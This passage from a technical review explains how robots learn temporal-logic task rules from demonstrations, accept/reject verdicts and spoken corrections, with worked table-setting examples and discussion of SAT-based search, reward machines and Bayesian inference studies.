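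A formula learner avoids some of this because its traces record only propositions. If the teacher carries the plate to the table by a clumsy route, the trace still shows only that the plate was put down. But a needless step that changes a proposition, such as putting down a fork to free a hand, does appear in the trace, and the learner may treat it as part of the task.

### Treating silence as acceptance

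Zhu and colleagues describe earlier methods that reward states in which nobody intervened. Whether that is reasonable depends on why nobody intervened. In their simulated driving experiments, human supervisors sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw the car drifting but waited to see whether it would recover.

The 2025 study probably makes silence look like a more reliable sign of success than it usually is, because participants had only one robot to watch and believed that they would be paid for its successes. Even so, if the reconstruction above is right, about one in nine uncorrected trials with the less competent robot was a failure, compared with only 2.5% with the more competent one. These figures conflict with Wang and colleagues' advice that learners be especially wary of silence when the robot is competent.

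Silence was a less reliable sign of success in a mock restaurant. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) gave customers a single button to tell a serving robot that something had gone wrong. In 50 tasks, customers pressed it eight times, and the robot recovered each time. Another seven tasks failed without a press, so customers reported 8 of 15 failures, and one in six of the tasks without a press had failed. Some people did not notice the mistake. Others, especially schoolchildren, tended not to press the button even when the robot failed. Terashima and colleagues add that these customers were watching the robot closely, and that people in an ordinary restaurant might catch fewer failures.

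People may also keep quiet on purpose. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of robots learning a task and asked how they would help. Some said they would hold back, to let the robot become independent or to see whether it had really learned. The participants could not intervene, so this is evidence only of what people say they would do.

Temporal rules make a teacher's silence even harder to interpret. Silence during a run shows at most that nothing has gone wrong yet. Only silence after the robot has finished could count as acceptance of the run, and by then the teacher may have left the room.

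Wang and colleagues argue that missed corrections do more harm than unnecessary ones, because an unnecessary correction still shows the robot a right way to do the task, whereas a missed one can lead it to treat a failure as correct. That argument fits learners that imitate the corrected movement. A learner that keeps only the formulas consistent with every recorded example discards the teacher's rule after either mistake, whether it wrongly records "bowl only" as accepted or "plate, then bowl" as rejected.

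## How does a learner compute a new formula from a counterexample?

We assume for now that every label the teacher gives is correct. After a counterexample, the learner can search again for the smallest formula that fits all the labels, or it can keep a list of every formula that fit the earlier labels and delete those that don't fit the new one. Earlier learners mostly search again, because an off-the-shelf program called a SAT solver can do most of the searching.

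### Searching with a SAT solver

A SAT solver takes a propositional formula, which has no temporal operators, and either finds variable values that make it true or reports that none exist. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, turned the search for a temporal formula into a series of such problems. For each size n, they write a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when some LTL formula of size n fits all the labels. They then read the LTL formula off the solution.

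The encoding treats the unknown LTL formula as n numbered nodes, each holding an operator or a proposition. Node n is the root, and the children of a node always have smaller numbers than the node itself. Three groups of variables describe the structure:

- x(i, s) is true if node i holds the symbol s, such as F or *bowl*;
- l(i, j) is true if node j is the left child of node i, or its only child;
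- r(i, j) is true if node j is the right child of node i.

Constraints on these variables give every node exactly one symbol, give every operator its children, and put a proposition at node 1.

A fourth group of constraints connects the formula's structure to the labelled runs. For each run, the variable y(i, t) is true if the subformula rooted at node i is true at step t. The constraints on y encode the meaning of each operator. If node i holds X and its child is node j, then y(i, t) must equal y(j, t + 1), except at the last step, where the strong next makes y(i, t) false. If node i holds F and its child is node j, then y(i, t) is true when y(j, t′) is true for some t′ ≥ t. The last constraints require y(n, 1), the value of the whole formula at the first step, to be true for every run the teacher accepted and false for every run the teacher rejected.

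Suppose the teacher has accepted "plate, then bowl" and rejected "plate" on its own, and the learner tries n = 2. One solution puts *bowl* at node 1 and F at node 2, which gives the formula F *bowl*. On the accepted run, *bowl* is false at step 1 and true at step 2, so F *bowl* is true at step 1, as the label requires. On the rejected run, *bowl* is false at the only step, so F *bowl* is false there.

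The learner starts at n = 1 and increases n until the solver finds a solution, so it always returns one of the smallest formulas that fit. If several formulas tie for smallest, Neider and Gavran express no preference among them, and the learner returns whichever one the solver finds first.

Finding a smallest formula is NP-hard even for very restricted kinds of temporal formula, as Raha and colleagues note, so no known method is fast in every case. They gave Neider and Gavran's tool 15 minutes for each of 256 sets of labelled runs, and it ran out of time on 85. Those sets contained between 50 and 2,000 runs, far more than most people would label for a robot. For large sets, Neider and Gavran offer a second algorithm that finds formulas for small subsets and joins them with a decision tree. It is faster, but its formulas were 1.41 times as large on average. When there are only a few corrections,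 the size of the formula is more likely to slow the search than the number of runs.

### Repeating the search after each counterexample

Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, put a solver of this kind inside a loop. They derived their encoding from automata, but Neider and Roy's survey judges it almost identical to the one above. The loop works as follows:

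1. Start with a size limit of 1 and no labelled runs.
2. Ask the solver for a formula within the limit that fits all the labels.
3. If there is none, raise the limit by one and go back to step 2.
4. If there is one, ask an oracle, which knows the target formula, whether the two are equivalent. If they are, stop. If not, add the oracle's counterexample to the labelled runs and go back to step 2.

The learner never has to lower the size limit, because a new label can only rule formulas out. If no formula of a given size fits the current labels, none will fit after more are added. The learner carries only this limit and the labelled runs from one round to the next. It ignores the old formula, so the new one may be very different.

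In the experiments, the oracle was a program that used automata to check whether the guess and the target were equivalent and, if not, to find a run on which they differed. The running time rose markedly for formulas larger than size eight.

A person watching a robot cannot fully replace this oracle. The robot plans its runs to satisfy its current formula, so if it executes them properly, the teacher sees only runs that satisfy it. If the teacher rejects one, the formula is too loose. But if the formula is too strict, the robot never performs the acceptable runs that the formula forbids, so the teacher has nothing to correct. To find such mistakes, the learner needs another demonstration or must try a run that its formula forbids.

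### A worked sequence of labels

The table example shows what this search does over several corrections. To keep the search small, this version omits the fork and uses only the propositions *plate* and *bowl*. "Nothing" means a step where the robot places no object. A formula's size is the number of operators and propositions in it, with a negated proposition such as ¬plate counted as one, following Camacho and McIlraith. The operators are X, F, G, U, ∧, ∨ and →.

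The teacher first accepts "plate, bowl" and rejects "plate". No formula of size one fits, because a single proposition concerns only the first step, and both runs start with the plate. There are twelve formulas of size two, each with X, F or G in front of *plate*, *bowl* or one of their negations. Four of them fit. (If *fork* were also a proposition, X ¬fork would fit too, until the next label ruled it out.) The table shows the values of these four formulas on the first two runs and on the next three that the teacher labels.

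| Run | Label | F bowl | X bowl | F ¬plate | X ¬plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plate, bowl | accepted | true | true | true | true |
| plate | rejected | false | false | false | false |
| bowl, plate | rejected | true | false | true | false |
| plate, nothing, bowl | accepted | true | false | true | true |
| plate, nothing | rejected | false | false | true | true |

The third label rules out F bowl and F ¬plate. The fourth rules out X bowl, which leaves only X ¬plate. The fifth rules that out, so the learner must move on to formulas of size three.

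If the solver happens to start with F bowl, each later label is a counterexample to the formula the learner holds at the time. Its hypotheses are then:

| After the label | Hypothesis | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| plate, rejected | F bowl | the bowl goes down at some point |
| bowl, plate, rejected | X bowl | the bowl goes down at the second step |
| plate, nothing, bowl, accepted | X ¬plate | there is a second step, and the plate does not go down at it |
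| plate, nothing, rejected | X F bowl | the bowl goes down at some step after the first |

The meaning changes abruptly from one formula to the next. X ¬plate does not mention the bowl, although the formulas before and after it are only about the bowl. A robot that planned with X ¬plate could do nothing for two steps and stop, which is worse than anything F bowl would have allowed, even though X ¬plate fits more labels.

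The result also depends on how size is counted. Neider and Gavran count ¬plate as two symbols, so X ¬plate has size three, the same as X F bowl. After the fourth label, their solver could return either. So the counting convention, which is unrelated to setting tables, may determine whether the robot goes through a phase of ignoring the bowl.

X F bowl fits all five labels but is still wrong. It does not require a plate, so a robot could wait one step and then put down only the bowl. It also allows "nothing, bowl, plate", which has the order backwards. Another formula of size three, F G bowl, also fits the labels. On a finite run it means that the bowl goes down at the last step, so it would forbid adding a fork after the bowl.

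Suppose the teacher now rejects "nothing, bowl". That rules out every remaining formula of size three. At size four, plate ∧ F bowl fits. It requires the robot to start with the plate and place the bowl at some point. This gets the order right but is too strict, because it forbids waiting a step before placing the plate. If the teacher then accepts "nothing, plate, bowl", the learner can move to F(plate ∧ F bowl), which has size five and requires a plate followed by a bowl.

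That formula agrees with the teacher's rule, F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), as long as the robot places each object only once. The learner's formula accepts "bowl, plate, bowl", the run in which the teacher rescues a misplaced bowl, but the teacher's rule rejects it. The teacher's rule has size six, so a learner that always takes the smallest formula cannot return it until the labels rule out every smaller formula.

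Even outside toy examples, a learned formula can classify runs correctly without describing the target behaviour. Camacho and McIlraith tested their learner on a planning problem in which an agent assembles and ships five orders. They defined four behaviours, each with its own fixed shipping order, and had the learner distinguish one behaviour from the other three. Most of the learned formulas had size three and did not describe the target behaviour. One specified only that order 5 remains unshipped until the number of available stacks reaches a certain value. It still classified the test runs perfectly, because the planning problem's constraints made this detail enough to tell the four behaviours apart.

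That is fine for recognising behaviour, but a robot that used the formula as its goal would not have to ship the orders in the right sequence. Raha and colleagues noticed a related problem when they built test sets. If they drew runs at random and labelled them with a known formula, a much smaller formula could often separate the accepted runs from the rejected ones. A teacher who rejects whatever mistakes the robot happens to make may also produce examples that a smaller formula than the intended one can separate.

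### Keeping every formula that still fits

Roy and Huang avoid repeating the search by storing the version space. Their program starts with the propositions and their negations, then combines these with operators to build larger formulas. It skips some formulas, such as F F bowl, that are equivalent to a smaller one, and adds a new formula to the version space only if it fits all the current labels.

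When a new run is labeled, the program needs to check the formulas on this list against only that run, because they all fit the earlier labels. If the list becomes empty, the class was too small, and the program adds formulas of the next size.

The learner still has to keep refuted formulas, because it builds larger ones from them. In the worked example, the third label refutes F bowl, but after the fifth label the learner needs X F bowl, which contains it. The learner therefore stores every formula smaller than the size it is currently building, whether or not the formula fits the labels.

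Listing every formula uses a lot of memory as formulas grow. Before the program discards duplicates, the example's two propositions and seven operators give 12 formulas of size two, 100 of size three and 48,972 of size six, which is the size of the teacher's rule. Adding propositions increases these numbers. For targets of size seven, Roy and Huang report 8.8 seconds for this method and 22.4 seconds for a version based on a SAT solver. The solver-based version can still be better for very large classes, because it describes the version space with constraints instead of listing every formula.

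Given the same labels and the same class, the same formulas are consistent under both methods. Keeping the whole list has the advantage of showing which formulas the labels have not yet ruled out. After the third label in the example, both X bowl and X ¬plate remain, and they classify the run "plate, nothing, bowl" differently. A learner that holds both can query the teacher about that run, which is how Roy and Huang's learner chooses its questions. A learner that has searched only for one smallest formula may hold X bowl with no record that another formula also fits the labels.

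Neider and Gavran point out that a solver can produce further formulas on request. But a formula may have several encodings, and the learner has to block all of them to stop the solver from returning it again.

Searching again makes it easier to recover from a wrong label, because the learner can drop that label and rerun the solver on the rest. A version-space learner has already deleted the formulas that the label ruled out, possibly including the correct one, and has to find them again.

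### Relearning a reward machine

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar loop for an agent that learns by trial and error to collect rewards, but the hypothesis is a reward machine instead of a formula. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the propositions at each step, moves between its states and outputs a reward.

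For the table, a suitable machine has three states: "no plate yet", "plate down" and "over". Placing the plate moves it from "no plate yet" to "plate down". Placing the bowl moves it from either of these states to "over", with a reward of 1 if the plate was already down and 0 otherwise. The machine gives the agent the memory it needs, since the reward for placing the bowl depends on what happened earlier.

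For each state of the machine, the agent learns a q-function, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. These q-functions determine its policy (how it chooses actions). After each episode, the program compares the rewards the agent received with those the machine predicted. If they differ, the episode is a counterexample. The program stores it and infers a smallest machine that fits all the stored counterexamples, and the agent continues with the new machine.

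The program does not store episodes that agreed with the machine, so a new machine may get some of them wrong. That does little harm when the agent can run thousands more episodes and meet the same situation again. A robot that depends on a person's labels should also keep the runs on which its formula was right, because each label takes the teacher some effort.

In the basic version of the algorithm, the agent discards everything it has learned about acting whenever the machine changes. A faster version waits a fixed number of episodes before relearning the machine, and it copies a q-function from an old state to a new one if the two states are equivalent. Two states are equivalent if, starting from them, both machines would output the same rewards for every possible sequence of propositions.

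Suppose the old machine gave a reward of 1 for the first bowl, with or without a plate. The robot places a bowl without a plate, receives no reward, and the program eventually infers the three-state machine described above. The old starting state is equivalent to "plate down" in the new machine, because in both states the next bowl earns 1 and nothing else earns a reward. The robot therefore keeps what it has learned about placing the bowl and only has to learn to place the plate first.

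Often, however, nothing useful carries over. If the robot instead discovers that putting down a fork cancels the reward, then every unfinished state of the new machine responds to "fork, bowl" differently than the old starting state did, so none is equivalent to it. The robot has to relearn how to place the bowl, even though that part of the task has not changed.

Xu and colleagues tested the faster version on a simulated car that had to reach a destination while obeying right-of-way rules. This version learned an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps. Two comparison methods that did not infer a machine still received almost no reward after as many as two million steps. In one typical training run, the final machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every run possible on that map.

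The researchers also proved that the algorithm almost surely reaches an optimal policy in the limit if episodes are long enough, but the required length grows exponentially with the number of states in the environment. Another of their tests used an office grid of 108 cells. If each cell is one state, the proof requires episodes of more than 10³² steps, but the researchers used 1,000. The experiments also inferred machines with a faster method, which the proof does not cover. The theorem therefore does not explain the good experimental results.

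These counterexamples come from rewards, not from people. The environment checks every episode automatically, whereas a teacher labels a few runs and misses some mistakes. The method also assumes that somebody has already built the reward signal. For the table, that would take a system that can tell whether the plate went down before the bowl, and its builder would already need to know the rule.

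### When the rewards are noisy

The method of Xu and colleagues also assumes that the same sequence of events always earns the same reward. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) drop that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the longer version of a 2022 conference paper. In one of their examples, an agent collects ore and sells it at a price that varies, so two identical runs may earn rewards of 0.95 and 1. No ordinary reward machine can fit both. Even when no two runs contradict each other, the learner tends to keep adding states to explain differences that are only noise.

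Their machines output a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. The learner must know in advance how far a reward can stray from its average, and it treats an episode as a counterexample only if some reward falls outside that margin. It first tries a small repair, keeping the machine's states and transitions and adjusting only the average rewards. If no adjustment fits all the counterexamples, it solves for a new smallest machine. After either repair, it uses all the recorded episodes that fit the new machine to improve its estimates of the averages, and the agent restarts learning its q-functions from scratch.

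In the ore example, this learner reached an optimal policy, while the original algorithm kept inferring larger machines until it ran out of time. Without noise, the two performed equally well.

Trying the smaller repair first could also suit STL formulas, where a correction may mean only that a threshold is slightly off. But the method would not help with a teacher who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Suppose an accepted run counts as 1 and a rejected run as 0. To tolerate a wrong verdict, the margin would have to be at least 0.5 if the average is 0.5, and larger otherwise. A machine that always predicts 0.5 would then fit every verdict, and the learner would never find a counterexample.

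## How does a Bayesian learner weigh a correction against demonstrations?

After a single wrong label, a learner that requires a consistent formula discards the correct rule, while a Bayesian learner only lowers that rule's probability, which later evidence can raise again.

Shah and colleagues (2020) treat a demonstration and a verdict on the robot's own run as the same kind of evidence, a labelled trace. How far a label shifts the probabilities of the candidate formulas depends on how many clauses each has and on a small constant, ε, which the model uses whenever a formula gives the wrong verdict on a labelled run.

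### Candidate formulas and their prior probabilities

Every candidate has the form

φ = φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order.

The global part contains clauses such as G ¬fork, the eventual part clauses such as F bowl, and the ordering part clauses such as ¬bowl U plate. The teacher's rule, F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), has one eventual clause, one ordering clause and no global clause. The template joins clauses only with "and", so it cannot express "a plate or a tray" unless someone supplies a proposition with that meaning.

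Each formula has a prior probability, its probability before any evidence arrives. In the 2018 version of the model, Shah and colleagues include each possible global or eventual clause with probability 0.8. They offer three ways to draw the ordering clauses, one of which shuffles the objects into a line and cuts the line after each object with probability 0.3. Objects in the same piece must be placed on the table in their order in the line. With only a plate and a bowl, the plate must go first in 35% of draws, the bowl in 35%, and neither in 30%, so the prior favors requiring an order.

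Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each formula after the evidence:

P(φ | evidence) ∝ P(φ) × the product of P(trace, label | φ) over all labelled traces.

There are usually too many formulas to check one by one, so the program estimates the posterior by sampling. It repeatedly proposes a formula and either moves to it or keeps the current one, depending on how the two compare. The share of samples for each formula approximates its posterior probability. In the 2018 experiments, 10,000 samples took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with fifty.

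### How much one label counts

The remaining term is the likelihood, P(trace, label | φ). Calculating it properly would require a model of how people set tables. Shah and colleagues use a rough substitute that depends only on the number of clauses.

Suppose a formula has n clauses. As in the blame problem, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes the whole formula true. If all combinations are equally likely, one run in 2ⁿ satisfies the formula. If demonstrations are drawn at random from the runs that satisfy the true formula, each is 2ⁿ times as likely to be drawn as it would be from all runs. A strict formula therefore gains more support than a loose one from every demonstration that fits both. This is the size principle, which Shah and colleagues take from Joshua Tenenbaum's work on how people learn concepts.

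For rejected runs, the other 2ⁿ − 1 combinations matter. They make up (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ of all runs, so each rejected run is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ − 1) times as likely as it would be among all runs. The resulting weights are:

| Label | Formula true on the run | Formula false on the run |
|---|---|---|
| accepted | 2ⁿ | ε |
| rejected | ε | 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ − 1) |

To compare two formulas, the learner divides their weights. If the teacher rejects a run that violates both, and the formulas have k and m clauses, the ratio is

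[2ᵏ/(2ᵏ − 1)] ÷ [2ᵐ/(2ᵐ − 1)] = 2ᵏ(2ᵐ − 1) / (2ᵐ(2ᵏ − 1)).

(The 2020 paper has a misprint in this equation. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations*, give it correctly.)

When one formula has three clauses and the other has two, the ratio is 6/7, so the rejection slightly favours the looser formula. The stricter formula rules out more runs, which makes any particular violation a little less likely under it. As long as both formulas have at least one clause, such a rejection cannot change their odds by more than a factor of two. A rejection matters only when some candidate would have allowed the run, and ε then determines how strongly it counts.

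### A worked example

Take two candidates:

- ordered: G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), with three clauses and a prior of 0.3
- unordered: G ¬fork ∧ F bowl, with two clauses and a prior of 0.7

Both formulas forbid forks, which the teacher does not mind, but we set that error aside for now. The odds of the ordered formula, its probability divided by that of the other formula, start at 3/7. The teacher demonstrates "plate, then bowl" twice and rejects "bowl only". Later, perhaps in a hurry, the teacher accepts "bowl only".

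| Evidence | Odds of "ordered" multiplied by | Its probability if ε = 0.1 | Its probability if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "plate, then bowl" accepted | 8/4 = 2 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| "plate, then bowl" accepted again | 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| "bowl only" rejected | 8/(7ε) | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| "bowl only" accepted | ε/4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two demonstrations fit both formulas, but they are enough to make the initially less likely formula the more likely one. The rejection then has a much larger effect. With ε = 0.01, it multiplies the odds by 114, which is equivalent to almost seven further demonstrations of "plate, then bowl". With ε = 0.1, it is equivalent to three and a half. The weight of a correction relative to a demonstration therefore depends on ε, and the 2020 paper gives no value for ε.

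The rejection has less effect on what the robot does. When Shah and colleagues' robot is not asking for a verdict, it plans using the whole posterior, scoring each run by the probability that it is acceptable minus the probability that it is not. "Plate, then bowl" satisfies both formulas and gets the highest possible score, 1, before and after the correction. "Bowl only" scores −0.26 after the two demonstrations. The robot would therefore have placed the plate first anyway, and the teacher would never have seen the mistake in ordinary use. The learner found it because, when it asks for a verdict, it performs the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to one half.

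### When two labels contradict each other

The last row of the table is the same for every ε. The rejection multiplied the odds by 8/(7ε), the acceptance multiplied them by ε/4, and together they make

8/(7ε) × ε/4 = 2/7.

Each formula mismatches one label, so each has one factor of ε, and these cancel when the learner compares the two. The final probabilities don't show that the teacher said both yes and no to the same run. The order of the labels also doesn't matter, because the learner only multiplies, so it cannot treat the second label as a change of mind.

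After one acceptance and one rejection, the probability of the ordered formula drops from 0.63 to 0.33, because the model gives more weight to a correctly predicted acceptance than to a correctly predicted rejection. The acceptance favours the unordered formula by a factor of 4, while the rejection favours the ordered one by a factor of only 8/7. The imbalance grows with the number of clauses. If an eleven-clause formula forbade the run and a ten-clause formula allowed it, the same pair of labels would favour the ten-clause formula by about 1,000 to 1.

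This imbalance is hard to justify when the robot chose the run. The size principle assumes that the teacher picked an example from among the acceptable ones, so the choice itself is evidence, which is reasonable for a demonstration. But if the robot performs "bowl only" and asks for a verdict, the teacher supplies only the verdict. Two formulas that both predict that verdict should then get equal credit, but the 2020 model gives the stricter one more.

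Shah and colleagues describe a simpler likelihood without this problem. It gives a formula 1 − ε for each label the formula predicts correctly and ε for every other label, regardless of how many clauses the formula has, so opposite labels on the same run cancel exactly. However, it did worse when used on demonstrations alone. In a simulated task where an agent had to visit four points in a fixed order, it gave high probability to simple formulas that fitted every demonstration but specified little of the task. A learner could use the size principle for demonstrations and the simpler likelihood for verdicts, but the 2020 model does not separate the two.

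### Choosing ε

The constant ε should reflect how often teachers are wrong. The 2020 paper assumes that every demonstration is acceptable and every verdict on the robot's runs is correct, so ε could be arbitrarily small.

The fallible teacher in the earlier example stops 94% of failing runs and 6% of good ones. If the same rates apply to verdicts on finished runs, a rejection is about 16 times as likely for a bad run as for a good one, so it should multiply the odds by about 16. In the two-formula example, that requires ε ≈ 0.07. An acceptance should shift the odds by about the same factor in the other direction, but that requires ε ≈ 0.26. No single value of ε fits both, which is another consequence of rewarding the two kinds of label differently.

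The 2018 and 2023 papers set ε by a rule of thumb. Shah and colleagues wanted one demonstration that violates a formula to cancel four that satisfy it. In their dinner-table data, with all 71 demonstrations and one of the priors, the most probable formula required the fork before the spoon, which is not part of the task. Four demonstrations violated this order. If each cancels four of the other 67, that still leaves 51 in favor of the extra clause. A learner that required every demonstration to satisfy the formula would have rejected the clause at the first violation.

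The published expression for ε is harder to interpret. It comes to about 103 for this task, so it cannot be a probability. It may be a penalty subtracted from the log-likelihood. One violation would then offset the support that four satisfying demonstrations give a formula with all 37 possible clauses. In that case, the four exceptions should easily have eliminated the fork-before-spoon rule, so either the program used a smaller penalty or the sampling missed the better formula.

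### What rejections cannot remove

The candidates now also include the teacher's actual rule, F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate). It has two clauses and differs from the ordered formula only in allowing forks. If the two formulas start out equally probable, then after two demonstrations of "plate, then bowl" the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the ordered formula, which forbids forks. "Bowl only" violates both formulas, so rejecting it multiplies these odds by 6/7 and leaves them at about 3.4 to 1.

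More rejections would barely help. Adding a clause to a formula can only make it false on more runs, so a formula that explains a rejection still explains it with a needless clause attached. Each such rejection counts against the needless clause only by the factor of 6/7, so it takes four or five to offset one demonstration. With longer formulas the factor is even closer to 1.

An accepted run that breaks the needless clause is strong evidence against that clause. If the teacher accepts "fork, plate, bowl", the odds of the fork ban fall by a factor of 4/ε, or 400 if ε is 0.01.

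Identical demonstrations, by contrast, strengthen the learner's belief in the needless clause that bans forks. Five repetitions of "plate, then bowl" favour the ban by 32 to 1, because under the model half of all acceptable runs would include a fork if forks were allowed, and five in a row without one would have a probability of only 1 in 32. But a teacher who repeats a habit would also produce five such runs, even if forks were allowed.

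Ordering clauses inflate the effect further, because the template adds one for every pair of objects in a required sequence, even when the pair's order already follows from the others. A fixed order of five objects has ten ordering clauses, so each demonstration that follows it multiplies its weight by 1,024. But five objects have only 120 possible orders, so if the robot always places all five, a random run would follow the required order once in 120 times. The model therefore overstates how unlikely a demonstration is to follow a long sequence by chance.

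### The 2020 simulation

In the simulation where demonstrations alone made a learner confident but less accurate, the tasks had up to five places to visit and five threats to avoid. Shah and colleagues compared three learners: one that saw only demonstrations ("batch"), one that received verdicts on runs it had chosen ("active"), and one that received verdicts on runs made of random actions ("random").

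The researchers scored each formula in a posterior by dividing the number of clauses it shares with the true formula by the number of clauses that appear in either. The posterior's score is the average over its formulas. In the table example, the ordered formula shares two clauses with the teacher's rule and has one extra, so it scores 2/3. F bowl alone scores 1/2. A needless ban and a missing requirement lower the score in much the same way, although they lead to very different behaviour.

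The active learner had the highest median similarity, and its lead grew with the number of labelled runs. The random learner stayed uncertain for longest, which makes sense because most random runs violate every plausible formula and so give the learner almost no information. The batch learner's misplaced confidence is expected given the likelihood, since each demonstration that fits an unnecessary clause makes that clause more probable.

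Shah and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks*, had found the same pattern in a preliminary simulation. They also simulated a learner that chose its questions by modifying only its most probable formula, and it ended up less certain than either the active or the batch learner.

The simulation was a favourable test of the model because the true formulas came from the priors developed for it and the verdicts were always right.

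### The 2020 user study

The results with people were different. Shah and colleagues recruited 18 participants, three of whom could not finish because the robot's hardware failed. The other 15 each taught a robot arm to set a table, once with each of the three methods. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to go down in that order, but the fork and knife could go down at any point. With the batch method, participants gave five demonstrations. With each of the other two, they gave two demonstrations and judged three runs by the robot.

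Learning from demonstrations alone did best, with an average similarity of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.98). The active learner scored 0.86 (0.82 to 0.92), which was statistically significantly lower than demonstrations alone and higher than the random learner. The true formula has eight clauses, five for the objects and three for the order. Adding one needless clause gives a score of 0.89, so the active learner was typically off by about one clause. The researchers had expected active learning to beat demonstrations alone.

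One likely reason is that the participants were good teachers, whereas the simulated demonstrations were not chosen to teach. Some participants said they had varied their demonstrations on purpose. One had shown the robot five different orders to make clear that the dinner plate must come before the small plate but the fork and knife could come in either order.

Varied demonstrations are very effective in this task. Suppose someone demonstrates "fork, knife, dinner plate, small plate, bowl" and then "dinner plate, small plate, bowl, knife, fork". The second run keeps the order of the plates and bowl, which matters, and reverses every other pair. Together, the two runs rule out all the unnecessary ordering clauses, and the size principle then favours the three that remain. A yes-or-no verdict on a run the robot chose is unlikely to be as informative.

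When the researchers repeated the simulation 15 times with this rule, active learning no longer had its usual advantage. They concluded that which method works better also depends on the rule the robot has to learn.

The participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the robot's learning 9.06 out of 10 after demonstrations only, 9.00 after active learning and 8.60 after random runs, and the differences were not significant. They had watched only three test runs each time, and a robot that obeys a needless clause usually still sets the table correctly. Some participants said they would have liked to know how confident the robot was or how it decided on an order.

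If a demonstration is worth more than a verdict when the teacher is careful and less when the teacher is careless, the robot could choose which to ask for. Shah (2021), in *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, developed a learner that does this by estimating whether another demonstration or a verdict on one of its own runs would refine its posterior more. In that work, the choice allowed the robot to converge to the true specification even when the teacher did not select examples to be instructive.

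### Learning from accepted and rejected examples in air-combat exercises

Shah and colleagues (2023) applied the same likelihoods to a fixed set of labelled runs, without asking the teacher any questions. They used only accepted runs in two of their three test domains, the simulated navigation tasks and the dinner table. They also used rejected runs in the third, which consisted of 24 simulated air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft and a varying number of enemies. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise had achieved three objectives: gaining air superiority, destroying a target within a time window, and losing no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft.

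The learner inferred a formula for each objective from 18 exercises and predicted the expert's verdicts on the other six. The researchers repeated this four times, so every exercise served once as a test. They compared the learner with two kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a transformer, using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

| Learner | Air superiority | Target destroyed | Losses limited |
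|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learner, better prior | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The Bayesian model matched the expert better than the LSTM, which predicted the more common outcome every time, but the transformer did better than the Bayesian model on two of the three objectives. The paper's conclusion that the Bayesian model matched the expert better than supervised learning did is therefore too broad. With only 24 exercises, the smaller gaps could easily be chance.

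The Bayesian learner had a clearer advantage when the researchers trained both systems only on successful exercises. The transformer predicted success every time, while the Bayesian learner recognised 63% of the failures for air superiority and for losses, and all of them for the target. It can do this because the size principle favours a formula that excludes something, even when the training data contains no failures.

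The same preference left needless clauses in the formulas, including those learned from all 24 exercises with their rejections. The formula for destroying the target required shooting down every hostile aircraft, which the researchers considered unnecessary. The formula for limiting losses required the strike aircraft to reach their target and release their weapons. Neither is part of keeping losses low, but both often happened in low-loss exercises. Labelling more failed exercises could not remove these clauses. Removing them would have taken successful exercises that violated them, such as a mission that turned back early and brought nearly everyone home.

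## How do spoken or written corrections change the formula?

The mission commander in Shah and colleagues' air-combat exercises could have removed the needless clauses from the learned formulas with a sentence or two. In a spoken or written correction, a person can state directly what a learner would otherwise have to infer from labelled runs. But a program or a person has to translate the correction into logic first, and either the correction or the translation may be wrong.

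Some systems add the teacher's sentence to the formula as a new clause, and others let the teacher edit the part of the formula that came from a particular phrase. A sentence can also help a learner choose among formulas that already fit the examples, or narrow down where it searches.

### Adding a requirement

Suppose the learner's current formula is F bowl and the teacher says "plate first". If a program translates the correction as ¬bowl U plate and joins it to the old formula with "and", the result is exactly the teacher's rule, F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate). In the earlier worked example, the search for the smallest formula needed seven labels to get close to this rule.

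"Plate first" has another reasonable translation, F bowl → (¬bowl U plate), which requires a plate only if a bowl is placed. The choice makes no difference here because the old formula already requires a bowl. If the old formula had been *true*, the first translation would make the robot fetch a plate even when nobody wanted a bowl.

In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) added requirements to movements a robot had learned from demonstrations. In one task, the demonstrator used virtual-reality controllers to steer a robot arm and pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The container was hard to see from a distance, and the demonstrator often tipped the cup too early. The researchers therefore added the advice "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container", which they wrote in LTL by hand.

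Their program retrains the movement to minimise

imitation loss + η × constraint loss.

The imitation loss is the average squared distance between the new movement and the demonstration. The constraint loss measures how far the movement is from satisfying the formula, and the constant η sets its weight. For a comparison such as "speed at most 0.015", the constraint loss is how far the speed exceeds the limit. For G it is the largest loss at any step, and for F it is the smallest. The program uses smooth approximations of these maximums and minimums so that it can train by gradient descent.

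The demonstration broke the rule that the researchers then added. A learner that required the demonstration to satisfy its formula could not add that rule. Innes and Ramamoorthy avoid this problem by treating the demonstration as a movement to stay close to, not as one that must satisfy the formula.

They tested the method on two robot tasks and on four kinds of requirement for computer-generated curves:

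| Task | Added requirement | Constraint loss before | Constraint loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot pours | no tipping until close | 0.0833 | 0.0038 |
| robot reaches for a cube | avoid a bowl and visit another cube | 0.1143 | 0.0104 |
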